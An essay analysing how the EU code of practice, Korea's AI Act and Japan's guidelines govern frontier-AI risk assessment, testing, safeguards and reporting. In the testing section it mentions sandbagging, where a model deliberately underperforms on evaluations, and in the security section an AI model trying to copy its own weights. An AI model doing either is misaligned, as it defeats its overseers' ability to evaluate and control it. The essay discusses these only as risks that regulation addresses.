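During training, the company runs quick checks, such as automated tests, at points it has chosen in advance, for example each time the training compute doubles. It must complete a full assessment before release.

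The full assessment starts with a list of risks. The company must include the four specified risks and look for others, using what it knows about similar models, past incidents and any relevant information from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. It then uses published research, expert interviews, its own tests and other evidence to estimate the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

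The code is stricter about testing. A careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless, so testers must try to draw out everything the model can do, with at least as much skill as the people likely to misuse it. This can mean giving the model tools, letting it reason for longer or training it further. Testers also have to guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly on a test. Where appropriate, they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, or they could mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

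### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

To judge the results, the company defines risk tiers, which are levels of danger based mainly on what the model can do. It must be able to measure each tier, and at least one tier has to be higher than the model's current level. A simple set for biological weapons might be:

1. The model gives no more help than a textbook or a search engine.
2. It gives meaningful help to someone with basic training.
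3. It helps experts make a pathogen more dangerous than any they could make without it.

The company's framework might still allow the release of a model that reaches the second tier if certain safeguards are in place. But the company has to include a safety margin, because the model may improve after the tests, the testers may have missed something, and users may find ways around the safeguards.

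If the company judges a risk unacceptable, it can't proceed with the model's development, release or use until it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The same applies if it can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable.

The company makes this judgement itself and doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release. But the code does describe how responsibility should be divided within the company. A signatory meets the standard if a committee of its board oversees systemic risk, senior managers in areas such as research or product development manage it, and another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors their work. That executive can't also run research or product development, but the code doesn't give them a veto, so a chief executive who wants to launch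 may still make the final decision.

### Safeguards against misuse and theft

Safety mitigations reduce the harm a model can do to others. The code's examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and opening access gradually. Mitigations must withstand deliberate attacks, including fine-tuning, and suit the way the company releases the model. A filter on an API can work well, but it doesn't restrict someone running a downloaded copy. Removing material from the training data may still help in that case, because an attacker would have to teach the model the missing material.

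Security mitigations protect the weights from theft. The company must decide which attackers it is defending against. These must at least include outside groups of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The company must also protect against insiders, including an AI model trying to copy its own weights. The measures include a register of every device that holds the weights, encryption, and isolated environments for running the model.

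A foreign intelligence service could spend far more than €1 million on stealing a model. The code requires companies to consider other attackers they expect, but sets no specific standard for protection against states. This is a weakness, since a government that wanted a frontier model for cyberattacks would be among the attackers most able to steal one.

A model is exempt from all of these security requirements if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download. A thief would usually gain little by stealing such a model. But a model can be weaker overall and still better at one dangerous task, so the exemption is safe only if companies also compare dangerous capabilities.

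### Outside evaluators

A signatory must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially or operationally, and the company must give them adequate access, information and time. It must not store or analyse their test inputs or outputs without their express permission.

The first of two exceptions is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not score meaningfully higher on tests of general or dangerous capabilities, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The exception is useful for a smaller version of an existing model. The company in the example can't easily rely on it, because it has no earlier frontier model of its own to compare with.

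A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, but a model already on the market when the code came out in July 2025 can qualify without one if there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act. An established developer could therefore skip outside testing of a new model because it resembles one of the developer's older models that nobody has fully assessed under the code.

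The second exception is for a company that can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The call and another 20 business days for the tests would take eight weeks, so for a release on 1 October the search would need to begin by 6 August, and preferably much earlier.

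Outside testing continues after release. Unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

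### The Model Report

The Safety and Security Model Report contains the company's case for releasing a model. It must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, what would make that conclusion wrong, and how the company reached its decision. It also includes the results of all relevant evaluations, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The company must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any development done with the help of other AI models.

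The company must submit the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits an interim version without delay. In the example, the full report could arrive on 22 October, three weeks after the launch. The interim version contains the company's reasons for proceeding, but not necessarily the complete test results.

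| Document | When the company must complete it | When the AI Office must receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release | Within five business days of final approval |
| Model Report | Before release | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Updated Model Report | Before releasing a deliberate change that undermines the original case; otherwise within a reasonable time | Within five business days of final approval |

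The company must provide an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed. It publishes summaries of the framework and the report only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Small companies can submit less detailed reports.

This timetable gives the AI Office much better information about the company's policy than about the particular model. The office may read the framework months in advance, but it has no right under the code to see the Model Report before launch day. If the company publishes the weights, people could download them weeks before the office sees the full results.

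### Article 32 of the Korean Act

Article 32 of the Korean Act is much shorter than the EU code. According to BSA's summary, an operator must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI's lifecycle, and set up a risk-management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The operator must then submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

The Act leaves the method to a ministerial notice, which will be binding once it takes effect. The notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when BSA commented on it, and the ministry doesn't appear to have finalised it since. The draft sets out who the duties apply to, how to count training compute and how quickly to report incidents, with the first report due within 24 hours.

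BSA wants the ministry to wait until its working group has finished reviewing the Act. It argues that companies would otherwise write documents and set up procedures for duties that may soon change. It also wants companies to be allowed to use their existing incident-response systems, such as those based on the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the international standard ISO/IEC 27035. The second request seems easy to grant, because a company responding to a break-in gains nothing from running two procedures. Waiting for the working group would have a bigger drawback, because Article 32 would remain in force without any binding explanation of how to comply.

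For now, companies have only the ministry's non-binding guideline of January 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it explains how to identify, evaluate and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks, and how to monitor continuously. BSA complains that the draft notice doesn't explain how the notice relates to this guideline.

Article 32 doesn't require risk tiers, acceptance criteria or outside evaluators, and it doesn't make release depend on the results that the company submits to the ministry. It leaves the company to decide which safety measures are enough. In the social media post about the Act reported by ZDNet Korea, Vice Minister Ryu fairly described the article as requiring developers of very advanced AI to prepare measures to ensure its safety.

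A company that has followed the EU code could probably reuse most of its work in Korea. It would mainly have to check that its assessment covers effects on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights, and that its incident procedures meet the ministry's deadlines. A company that starts with the Korean rules would have much more work left to comply with the EU code.

### Japanese guidance

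Japan's AI Guidelines for Business carry no penalties, but they ask all AI developers to consider how their systems will behave in varied conditions and to look for ways to limit harm, such as guardrails. Developers of the most advanced systems should also follow the Hiroshima Process code of conduct.

Under the Hiroshima code, a developer should test its system at several points, particularly before release, using both its own staff and independent outsiders. The methods should include red-teaming (adversarial testing). The developer should reduce the risks it finds so that the system doesn't pose "unreasonable risks", and document its work. It should also have a risk-management policy, protect the model's weights from theft, watch for misuse after release, and publish a report on the capabilities and limits of each significant new system.

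These steps are largely the same as those in the EU code. The main difference is that the Hiroshima code doesn't specify how to carry them out. It has no risk tiers, no minimum testing period and no deadline for giving an authority the results. Developers also decide for themselves what counts as "unreasonable".

In March 2025, the Japanese AISI published version 1.10 of two testing guides, one on what to evaluate and one on how to carry out red-teaming. In October 2025, it studied specific threats that AI systems could pose to society, partly to decide how to revise the guides.

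### A model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose the company now runs a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. It asks 80 volunteers with basic biology training to do a harmless task that stands in for making a dangerous pathogen. Half use only the internet, and the other half also use a version of the model without safeguards. Three of the 40 volunteers without the model succeed, compared with 12 of the 40 with it, so the model raises the success rate from 7.5 to 30 percent.

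The company then repeats the study with its safeguards on, and the success rate falls back to 7.5 percent. But outside testers find a way around the safeguards in two days.

Under the EU code, the model has reached the second of the three tiers above. If the company's framework allows release at that tier only with reliable safeguards, the company can't release the model as planned. It could improve the filters and test them again, or initially limit access to vetted laboratories. If the new safeguards are reliable, the company can put the model on the market through its API, even though the dangerous knowledge remains in the weights. It must then protect those weights from theft and, in its Model Report, compare the risk with and without safeguards.

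The code therefore forbids release while the company considers the risk unacceptable, but it doesn't forbid the release of every model that can help with a biological weapon. Whether the company may release such a model could depend on how it does so. If it wanted to publish the weights, it would struggle to show that the risk was acceptable, because users could remove the filters and train away the refusals.

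The code allows the company to consider what other models can do, so it might argue that its release would add little danger because a free model already gives the same help. The study could support that argument only if the volunteers in the first group had used the free model. Otherwise, the company would need to test a third group that did. It would also have to consider whether its own model was easier to use.

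The code lets a company redact its Model Report where national security laws that apply to it require this. Most frontier developers are subject to American law, and the redactions could well include details of a test involving biological weapons. The AI Office might then learn that the company had found a serious danger without seeing exactly what the model could do.

A company that hasn't signed the code must still assess and mitigate the risk under Article 55. The article doesn't expressly ban release. A company that released the model with safeguards it knew were weak would struggle to argue that it had mitigated the risk, but the Commission would have to show what adequate mitigation required.

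The study reveals a risk to life, so Korean law requires the company to assess the risk, reduce it and submit the results to MSIT. Article 32 doesn't forbid release. The company could argue that even weak safeguards reduce the risk somewhat, and the article sets no required level. The study isn't a safety incident under the draft notice, because no one has been harmed.

The Hiroshima code comes closest to a plain prohibition. Its introduction calls on organisations not to develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety and security. Releasing this model with safeguards that outsiders can defeat in two days would be hard to reconcile with that request. But the code is voluntary, so the company could release the model in Japan anyway.

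### Should developers write their own acceptance criteria?

The obvious objection to the EU code is that it lets each company set the standard for judging its own model. Suppose one company places the boundary of the second tier at a 25 percent success rate in the uplift study, and another places it at 50 percent. If both studies find a rate of 30 percent, the first company has to add safeguards and the second may not have to. The second company also has a commercial reason to prefer the higher boundary, since safeguards cost money and can delay a launch.

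Competition makes this worse. A company that has promised to stop at a certain point may find on reaching it that a rival has already released a similar model. The code lets the company revise its framework if it explains the change. The explanation might be honest, for example that better evidence showed the original limit to be too cautious, but outsiders could struggle to tell whether the company had simply given in to commercial pressure.

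The usual reply is that fixed criteria would soon be out of date. A test that was hard for models when the experts finished the code in July 2025 may be too easy for the next generation to distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one. New models may also pose dangers that nobody thought to test for. The code therefore requires methods that are at least state-of-the-art, so that the standard can rise without a new text. The experts who led the drafting also asked the Commission to review the code regularly, perhaps every two years, and to make emergency updates in rare cases.

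The code also restricts which risk criteria a company can choose. The criteria must be measurable, include a safety margin and come with a justification, and the AI Office sees them unredacted. A company that set an unreasonably high limit would have to defend it to officials who had read its competitors' frameworks. This constrains companies, but only if those officials have the time and expertise to compare the frameworks.

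Even so, the reply is a stronger reason for the law not to fix the tests than for it not to fix an acceptable level of danger. Aviation regulators limit how likely a catastrophic failure may be and leave manufacturers considerable freedom in showing that an aircraft meets that limit. A similar rule could cap the probability that a model will contribute to a thousand deaths in a year, whatever tests the developer uses.

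This would be much harder for AI. Aircraft engineers have decades of data on how parts fail, but nobody has a comparable record of frontier models contributing to biological attacks. An estimate of one in a million could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and a company could choose assumptions that produced the answer it wanted. A precise legal limit might give a false impression of safety.

A more practical compromise would be to set minimum criteria for the worst risks and leave the rest to developers. For example, the law could bar a company from releasing a model that gives meaningful help with a biological weapon until outside testers have tried for a set period to defeat its safeguards and failed. The EU could add such minimums through the technical standards now in preparation. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the code as a way to help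 companies comply while other bodies develop those standards.

The objection applies more strongly to the Korean and Japanese rules. A signatory to the EU code must at least write down what it considers too dangerous before it decides on release, so officials can later compare the decision with what it wrote. Under Article 32 and the Hiroshima code, a company can decide what is acceptable after it sees the test results.

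## Legal force of the EU code, Korean rules and Japanese guidelines

Calling a document like the EU code "voluntary" confuses three questions: whether a company may decline to sign it, whether the company may decline to do what it describes, and what happens if the company declines. A developer can refuse to sign the EU code without breaking any law, but the Commission can still fine that developer for leaving out work that Article 55 requires. Korea's rules and Japan's guidelines have no signatories, so only the second and third questions apply to them.

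### Signing the EU code, or not

The EU code adds no binding duties to those in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the code. Companies may sign or withdraw at any time, and may sign only some of its chapters. If the AI Office updates the code, it will invite signatories to sign the new version, so signing the 2025 text doesn't commit a company to a stricter one.

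Signing the EU code gives a company an easier way to show that it complies with EU law. The European Commission says it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code, so they know roughly what officials will ask. A company that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for the duties in that chapter. The Commission also says signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently.

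A company that hasn't signed the code must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55(2), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code. It also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

The Commission expects non-signatories to report their measures without waiting for a request. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission's guidelines give no legal basis for this expectation. A company could therefore say nothing at first, but the Commission can then send a formal request for information. The European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text of the fining rule, allows fines for ignoring such a request or answering it misleadingly.

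The code therefore affects companies that reject it. The think tank interface calls it "technically voluntary" but says it shows how the Commission will probably interpret the Act. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) suggests that the AI Office may expect comparable standards from non-signatories, but adds that holding them to the code itself would undermine its voluntary nature. In practice the difference may be small, because a company that chooses other tests still has to convince officials who will probably use the code as their benchmark.

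### Why following the code doesn't guarantee compliance

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. A company that meets one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must treat it as complying with the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The Commission's *Article 53* lets providers rely on a code only until such a standard is published.

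The code gives no such presumption. If a signatory carries out every test in the code but the Commission still considers its assessment of biological risks inadequate, the company can't rely on its signature alone. Its adherence to the code is evidence that the Commission can weigh against other evidence.

The Commission would be in an awkward position, though, because it has itself judged the code adequate. It can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement, and a company that followed an officially endorsed method exactly would have a good defence against a charge of negligence. Following the code faithfully probably gives a company considerable protection, even though the Act doesn't promise any.

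CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that on 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion that the code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. Under the original Act, the Commission could instead have given the code "general validity" through an implementing act, which is binding (recital 117, in the version published by Mishcon de Reya). Some accounts overstate the code's legal force, including Latham & Watkins, who write that the EU's endorsement gave it "general validity".

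The Omnibus has since removed the Commission's power to approve codes by implementing act. According to its final text (Council of the EU, 2026), codes don't need formal approval because they have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. The Commission now only has to assess a code's adequacy and publish the result.

The drafting has a small flaw, because Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code although the procedure for approving one no longer exists. Read literally, they could require even signatories to prove compliance by other means. Recital 41 of the Omnibus shows that legislators didn't intend this, since it states that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital cites Article 54(2), almost certainly a mistake for Article 55(2), but this is unlikely to cause a court much difficulty.

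### When a signatory breaks a commitment

The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company infringed the Act, and some breaches of the code won't amount to an infringement. For example, a signatory that gives its testers 18 business days instead of the suggested 20 may still have evaluated its model properly. But a signatory that never tests for a risk the code requires it to assess will find it much harder to show that it met Article 55.

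The AI Office promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith during the first year, even if they hadn't yet implemented everything. That promise ended when enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the commitments a company made under a code. Orrick and Latham & Watkins both expect this to reduce fines for companies that adhere to the code. But Article 101 doesn't require commitments to count only in a company's favour. A company that promised in writing to run a test and then skipped it can hardly claim it didn't know the test mattered, so its signature could make negligence easier to prove.

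A signatory can withdraw from the EU code to avoid further commitments, but Article 55 still applies. Withdrawing shortly before a launch would also invite the information requests that signatories usually hope to avoid.

### The Korean hierarchy

South Korea has four levels of rules, which Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* lists in order as the Act, the decree, the notices and the guidelines. Each level fills in details of the one above and can't override it. The guidelines aren't binding, but the notices are, because Korean courts treat a ministry's notice as law when a statute delegates the details to the ministry and the notice stays within the limits of that delegation.

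| Frontier duty or rule | Where it sits | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify, assess and reduce risks; run a risk-management system; submit the results | Act, Article 32 | Yes |
| Conditions that decide which systems are covered | Decree, Article 24 | Yes |
| How to count training compute, when to submit results, how quickly to report incidents | Safety notice | Once it takes effect; still a draft in August 2026 |
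| Methods, examples and forms, including red-teaming practices | Safety guideline | No |

The missing notice matters because Article 32 requires companies to submit their results but doesn't say when. The ministry's September 2025 draft gave a company three months to submit them after confirming that its system was covered, and one month after a material change or a new risk. The company then had to report every year. Until a final notice sets deadlines like these, a company that delays can argue that it hasn't missed a deadline.

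According to Baker Botts, the guideline is meant to provide practical methods for applying the safety notice, such as three ways of measuring compute. But the notice isn't final, so companies have advice on carrying out a rule that doesn't yet bind them.

A Korean company may therefore ignore the guideline, but it must comply with Article 32. The ministry can't fine a company directly for breaching Article 32, because the Act's penalty clause doesn't list that article. It must first order the company to correct the breach, and can fine it if it disobeys the order. Following the guideline would help a company defend itself in an inspection, but the Act has no equivalent of the EU rule that lets providers rely on a code.

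### Japan's duty to cooperate

Article 7 of Japan's AI Promotion Act requires businesses to try to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and to cooperate with government measures. Oh-Ebashi (2025), a Japanese law firm, calls these "effort-based" and "cooperation" obligations. The wording is somewhat stricter for businesses than for citizens, who under Article 8 need only try to cooperate.

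The Act imposes a duty to "cooperate" but does not define the word, so a company that attends meetings and answers some questions could claim to have cooperated even if it rejects the advice it receives. White & Case describes this as a duty to comply with government policies, which is probably too strong.

Article 13 of the Act requires the government to issue the December 2025 guideline. The AI Guidelines for Business didn't originate under Article 13, because two ministries published the first version in April 2024, more than a year before parliament passed the Act. Neither document is binding, but officials have a slightly better argument against a company that ignores the December guideline, because they could say that it is a government measure under the Act and that the company has failed to cooperate.

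If the company still refused, the government could offer guidance under Article 16, or the AI Strategic Headquarters could ask for its cooperation under Article 25. The company could decline either. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act makes compliance with administrative guidance voluntary and forbids officials from treating anyone unfavourably for refusing it.

That rule also makes it harder to punish companies by publicly naming them. Oh-Ebashi reported in autumn 2025 that the idea of naming uncooperative businesses had come up in policy discussions, but that no formal mechanism existed. Officials can probably warn the public about a dangerous product, but naming a company for rejecting guidance looks more like a penalty and would be much safer legally if parliament authorised it.

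### How guidelines acquire legal effect indirectly

A government guideline can still help a Japanese court decide whether a developer was negligent. Under Article 709 of the Civil Code, someone who intentionally or negligently infringes another person's rights must pay for the damage. To assess negligence, a judge would ask what harm the developer could have foreseen and what precautions it should have taken, and a guideline is useful evidence on both points.

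A Japanese medical case shows how much legal weight written precautions can carry. In 1996, the Supreme Court ruled on an operation in which a patient's blood pressure was to be checked every five minutes after a spinal anaesthetic, as was common at the time. The drug's package insert called for checks every two minutes. The court held that negligence is presumed when a doctor ignores such a precaution without good reason and an accident results, and that following common practice was not enough to show proper care.

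A court might not treat an AI guideline the way it treats a package insert, because an insert gives precise instructions for one drug, whereas the December guideline recommends broad practices such as a risk-based approach. The Hiroshima code would be more useful to a claimant because it specifically calls for testing before release. Korea's Civil Code has a similar negligence rule in Article 750, and the ministry's safety guideline could serve as evidence in a claim under that article.

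The EU AI Act does not itself create a right to damages. Latham & Watkins expects claimants to rely on data protection law or other EU and national rules. The firm suggests that the records a company keeps under the code could help it defend such a claim. Those records could also help the claimant if they show that the company knew of a danger.

Negligence law, however, is a poor safeguard against catastrophe. Someone harmed by an engineered pathogen would have to prove that a test the developer did not run would have revealed the danger, that the developer would then have added a safeguard, and that the safeguard would have stopped the attacker. The compensation could also exceed everything the company owns, and beyond that point a larger potential award gives it no more reason to be careful.

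Contracts can make guidelines binding more directly. If a ministry buys an AI service on condition that the supplier follows a guideline, the contract requires the supplier to comply, and the ministry can seek the contract's remedies if it doesn't. White & Case lists procurement guidelines among the recommendations behind the Japanese Act. Such conditions could influence only developers that want government business.

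Existing statutes can also give a company's own promises some legal weight. Oh-Ebashi notes that Japanese law prohibits misleading product descriptions. If a developer falsely told customers that it had tested a model according to the guidelines, the authorities could act on that statement. A developer that made no such claim would avoid this risk, so the prohibition could encourage companies to say less.

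### A company that skips a test

Suppose the developer of the 2 × 10^26 FLOP model, which is subject to both Article 55 and Article 32, cancels the only planned test of whether the model helps people make biological weapons, to avoid a six-week delay to its launch in all three jurisdictions. The model has not harmed anyone so far.

If the developer has signed the EU code's safety chapter, it has broken its commitment to evaluate the risk of biological weapons, and the report it sends to the AI Office should show the gap. The Commission can then investigate a breach of Article 55. A developer that hasn't signed has made no such commitment but must still show that it evaluated the model adequately, perhaps with other tests or strong evidence from a very similar model. If it has no evidence on biological weapons, its legal position would be much the same as a signatory's, though officials might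 take longer to notice the gap.

In Korea, Article 32 doesn't prescribe this test, so the developer might comply if it assessed the risk in another way, such as by studying the published evidence and interviewing some experts. If it didn't assess the risk at all, it has broken the Act. The ministry could order it to carry out an assessment, but is unlikely to do so during the grace period.

The Japanese government could advise the developer to run the test, but the developer could refuse. No authority could currently punish the developer for cancelling the test, though the cancellation might later help a victim prove negligence.

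In practice, the developer would probably make one decision for all three markets. Once it has run the test for the EU, it has the results for Korea and Japan too. Japan may therefore get some of the benefit of European enforcement without having any of its own. It would lose that benefit if the developer released the model in Japan first or did not offer it in the EU.

### The Japanese case for soft law

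Supporters of Japan's approach think binding rules would be too slow for a technology that changes every few months. Officials can revise a guideline without going to parliament. Oh-Ebashi describes the AI Guidelines for Business as a "living document", and the ministries issued version 1.1 less than a year after the first version.

Supporters of Japan's guidelines also value cooperation with industry. Companies and researchers help write the guidelines, so the advice is more likely to be practical, and a company may be more open with officials who can't fine it. Supporters also worry that heavy regulation would discourage investment when Japan already trails other major countries in AI. If something goes wrong, they argue, existing privacy, copyright and consumer protection laws still apply and can lead to penalties.

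In May 2026, Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party argued in its *AI White Paper 2.0* that the debate over more or less regulation is coming to an end, because regulation alone can't make powerful AI safe. The party called for combining rules with technical controls, such as model evaluation and auditing, and with better knowledge among users. This is sensible, but it doesn't show that the rules should be voluntary, since an audit is more useful if a company can't refuse it.

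The argument about speed is stronger, but it supports non-binding rules on detail more than non-binding duties. The EU requires developers to evaluate their models and puts most of the methods in a code that it can revise without amending the EU AI Act. Japan could likewise require developers to test for catastrophic risks and leave the choice of tests to its guidelines. White & Case notes that Japan's own AI Act already directs the government to take legislative measures on AI.

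Existing statutes offer little fallback protection against this kind of danger. The laws that Oh-Ebashi discusses cover personal data, copyright and misleading information, and none requires a developer to find out whether its model can help someone make a pathogen.

Some evidence suggests that companies act without being legally required to. Several frontier developers published policies on dangerous capabilities before any law required them, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without any known government order. But these companies could expect regulation if they behaved badly, so their conduct is weak evidence of what developers do when they don't expect regulation.

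No one has good figures on compliance with the Japanese guidelines, because companies don't have to report whether they follow them. Under a draft Japanese code on AI and intellectual property from December 2025, companies would publish how they apply each principle or explain why they don't, according to White & Case. A similar code for dangerous capabilities would carry no fine, but would make skipped tests easier to spot.

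Japan has tried duties of effort before, with mixed results. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act of 1985 only required employers to make an effort to treat women equally in hiring and promotion. Many large companies responded with separate career tracks that kept most women out of senior jobs. In 1997, parliament replaced the duty of effort with a ban on discrimination and allowed the government to publicly name employers that ignored its recommendations. That change took twelve years, and a dangerous AI model could cause harm much sooner, although supporters of soft law can fairly say that the duty of effort prepared companies for the ban.

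## Which developers have accepted which rules

Most frontier developers promised to manage catastrophic risks before any of the three statutes required it. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that stated at what level it would consider a model's risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and two Korean companies, Naver and Samsung Electronics. No Japanese company signed.

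Later rules require more detail, and fewer of these companies have accepted them. The table combines the European Commission's signatory list as of September 2026, the OECD's list of Hiroshima reports as of 19 November, and press reports on Korean filings as of 7 August. Companies don't sign anything in Korea, so the last column shows whether a foreign developer has notified MSIT of a domestic representative, which the law requires only of developers above certain size thresholds.

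| Developer | EU code | Hiroshima report | Korean representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | April 2025, updated October 2026 | Notified |
| Google | Signed | April 2025, probably updated October 2026 | Application incomplete |
| OpenAI | Signed | April 2025, updated October 2026 | Not completed |
| Microsoft | Signed | April 2025, updated October 2026 | Not completed |
| Amazon | Signed | October 2025, no update | Not completed |
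| Mistral | Signed | None | Not completed |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | None | Not completed |
| Meta | Refused | None | Not completed |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI | Not signed | None | Not completed |
| LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Motif | Not signed | None | Not needed (Korean companies) |
| NTT | Not signed | April 2025, updated October 2026 | Not completed |
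| SoftBank, Preferred Networks | Not signed | April 2025, no update | Not completed |
| National Institute of Informatics (LLM-jp) | Not signed | None | Not completed |

### Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, down from the 26 first signatories that Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025. No frontier developer has left the list.

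Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's code of practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He has a point about the detail, since the code is far more specific than Article 55 of the Act, but a company can comply with that article without following the code. Meta published its own safety framework in February 2025 under the Seoul commitments, and it now has to persuade the Commission that its methods are adequate.

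xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In a post on 31 July 2025, it said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would seriously harm innovation, and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. For catastrophic risk, xAI's position is therefore the same as a full signatory's.

Neither company appears to have changed its position since. No Chinese, Korean or Japanese developer in the table has signed, and none seems to have explained why. The Korean and Japanese models are probably in the EU's lower tier, where the safety chapter doesn't apply, so their developers have less to gain from signing. This explanation is less convincing for the strongest Chinese models.

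### What a Hiroshima report contains

Hiroshima reporting began in February 2025. A developer answers a questionnaire based on the 11 actions in the Hiroshima code. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the questionnaire's subjects as risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research and the advancement of human interests. The answers describe the organisation's practices in general, whereas the EU's Model Report is a safety case for a particular model.

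The OECD publishes companies' answers in full and states that it doesn't review or verify them, and that taking part doesn't certify compliance with the Hiroshima code. Because the answers are public, companies must leave out confidential material, which would probably include the most useful results from testing whether a model can help make biological weapons. The OECD does analyse the reports as a group, and its next group analysis will use those it received by 1 September 2026.

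Companies can update their reports at any time, and the OECD encourages yearly updates. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have updated theirs. Google probably has too, but this is inferred from an American entry without a clear name. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) confirms that Google took part in the first round. Amazon's only report is now more than a year old.

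The OECD published 35 reports between October and 19 November 2026, compared with 25 in all of 2025. Few of the new participants build frontier models. Ten of the 35 reports came from French organisations, including the Paris transport operator RATP, but Mistral has never filed one. The only Korean participants are By My Side Labs, a small company, and Fayston Preparatory School, which has reported twice.

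Japanese companies have taken the process more seriously. Nine reported in 2025, and six of them, including NTT, NEC and Fujitsu, had updated their reports by October 2026. SoftBank and Preferred Networks had not. This is some evidence that voluntary reporting can work among companies with close ties to the government promoting it, but weaker evidence about frontier risk, since these companies mostly don't build the models that cause the most concern.

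No Chinese developer has reported, possibly in part because the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* limits participation to organisations in jurisdictions that meet certain conditions.

### Representatives in Korea

A Korean domestic representative is a person or company in Korea that deals with the ministry on a foreign operator's behalf. 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, explains that a foreign operator without an address or office in Korea must appoint one if it meets any of four conditions:

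- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year
- an average of at least a million Korean users a day in the last three months of that year
- a previous fine for disobeying an order from the ministry

For frontier models, the representative's main task is to submit the company's safety results under Article 32. If the representative breaks the law while doing so, the breach counts as the company's own. Before the Act took effect, people in the industry told Seoul Shinmun that representatives might be little more than a contact point for head office. The Act gives them slightly more to do than that, but it doesn't require them to have any authority over how the company trains or releases a model.

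By 7 August 2026, only Anthropic had completed the process, according to ZDNet Korea. Google had applied and was supplying further information, while OpenAI and others had not finished. Son reports in Digital Today that Anthropic's Korean subsidiary is its representative and that the named contact is a legal executive from headquarters.

Anthropic has far fewer Korean users than OpenAI. In August, ChatGPT had 17.1 million monthly users in Korea and Claude had 1.5 million, according to 세계일보's *대화 상대 넘어 ‘일하는 AI’로… 기업용 챗GPT 이용 28배 폭증*. OpenAI has said it will comply. It also signed an agreement with the Korean AISI in June to share methods for evaluating high-risk uses, so it has been willing to cooperate with Korean institutions even though it has not yet fulfilled a simple legal duty.

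A ministry official told Son that companies were still working out how much authority a representative should have. They worried less about the penalty than about how following Korean law might affect their contracts and their position under international law. ZDNet Korea adds that the companies already talk to the ministry regularly and may have seen no urgency. Some may also be waiting on a bill introduced in May that would give a company's Korean subsidiary priority as its representative.

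Another possible reason is that several of these companies have Korean subsidiaries, and the duty applies to operators with no address or office in the country. The ministry says the duty depends on who runs the service, so having a subsidiary doesn't exempt a company if its foreign headquarters runs the service.

The fine for failing to appoint a representative is 20 million won (about $15,000) and does not rise for repeat offences. That would hardly matter to a company with a trillion won in revenue. The ministry is largely not imposing fines during the grace period, but it says the duty already applies. It planned to meet the main foreign companies before the end of the year to press them to file.

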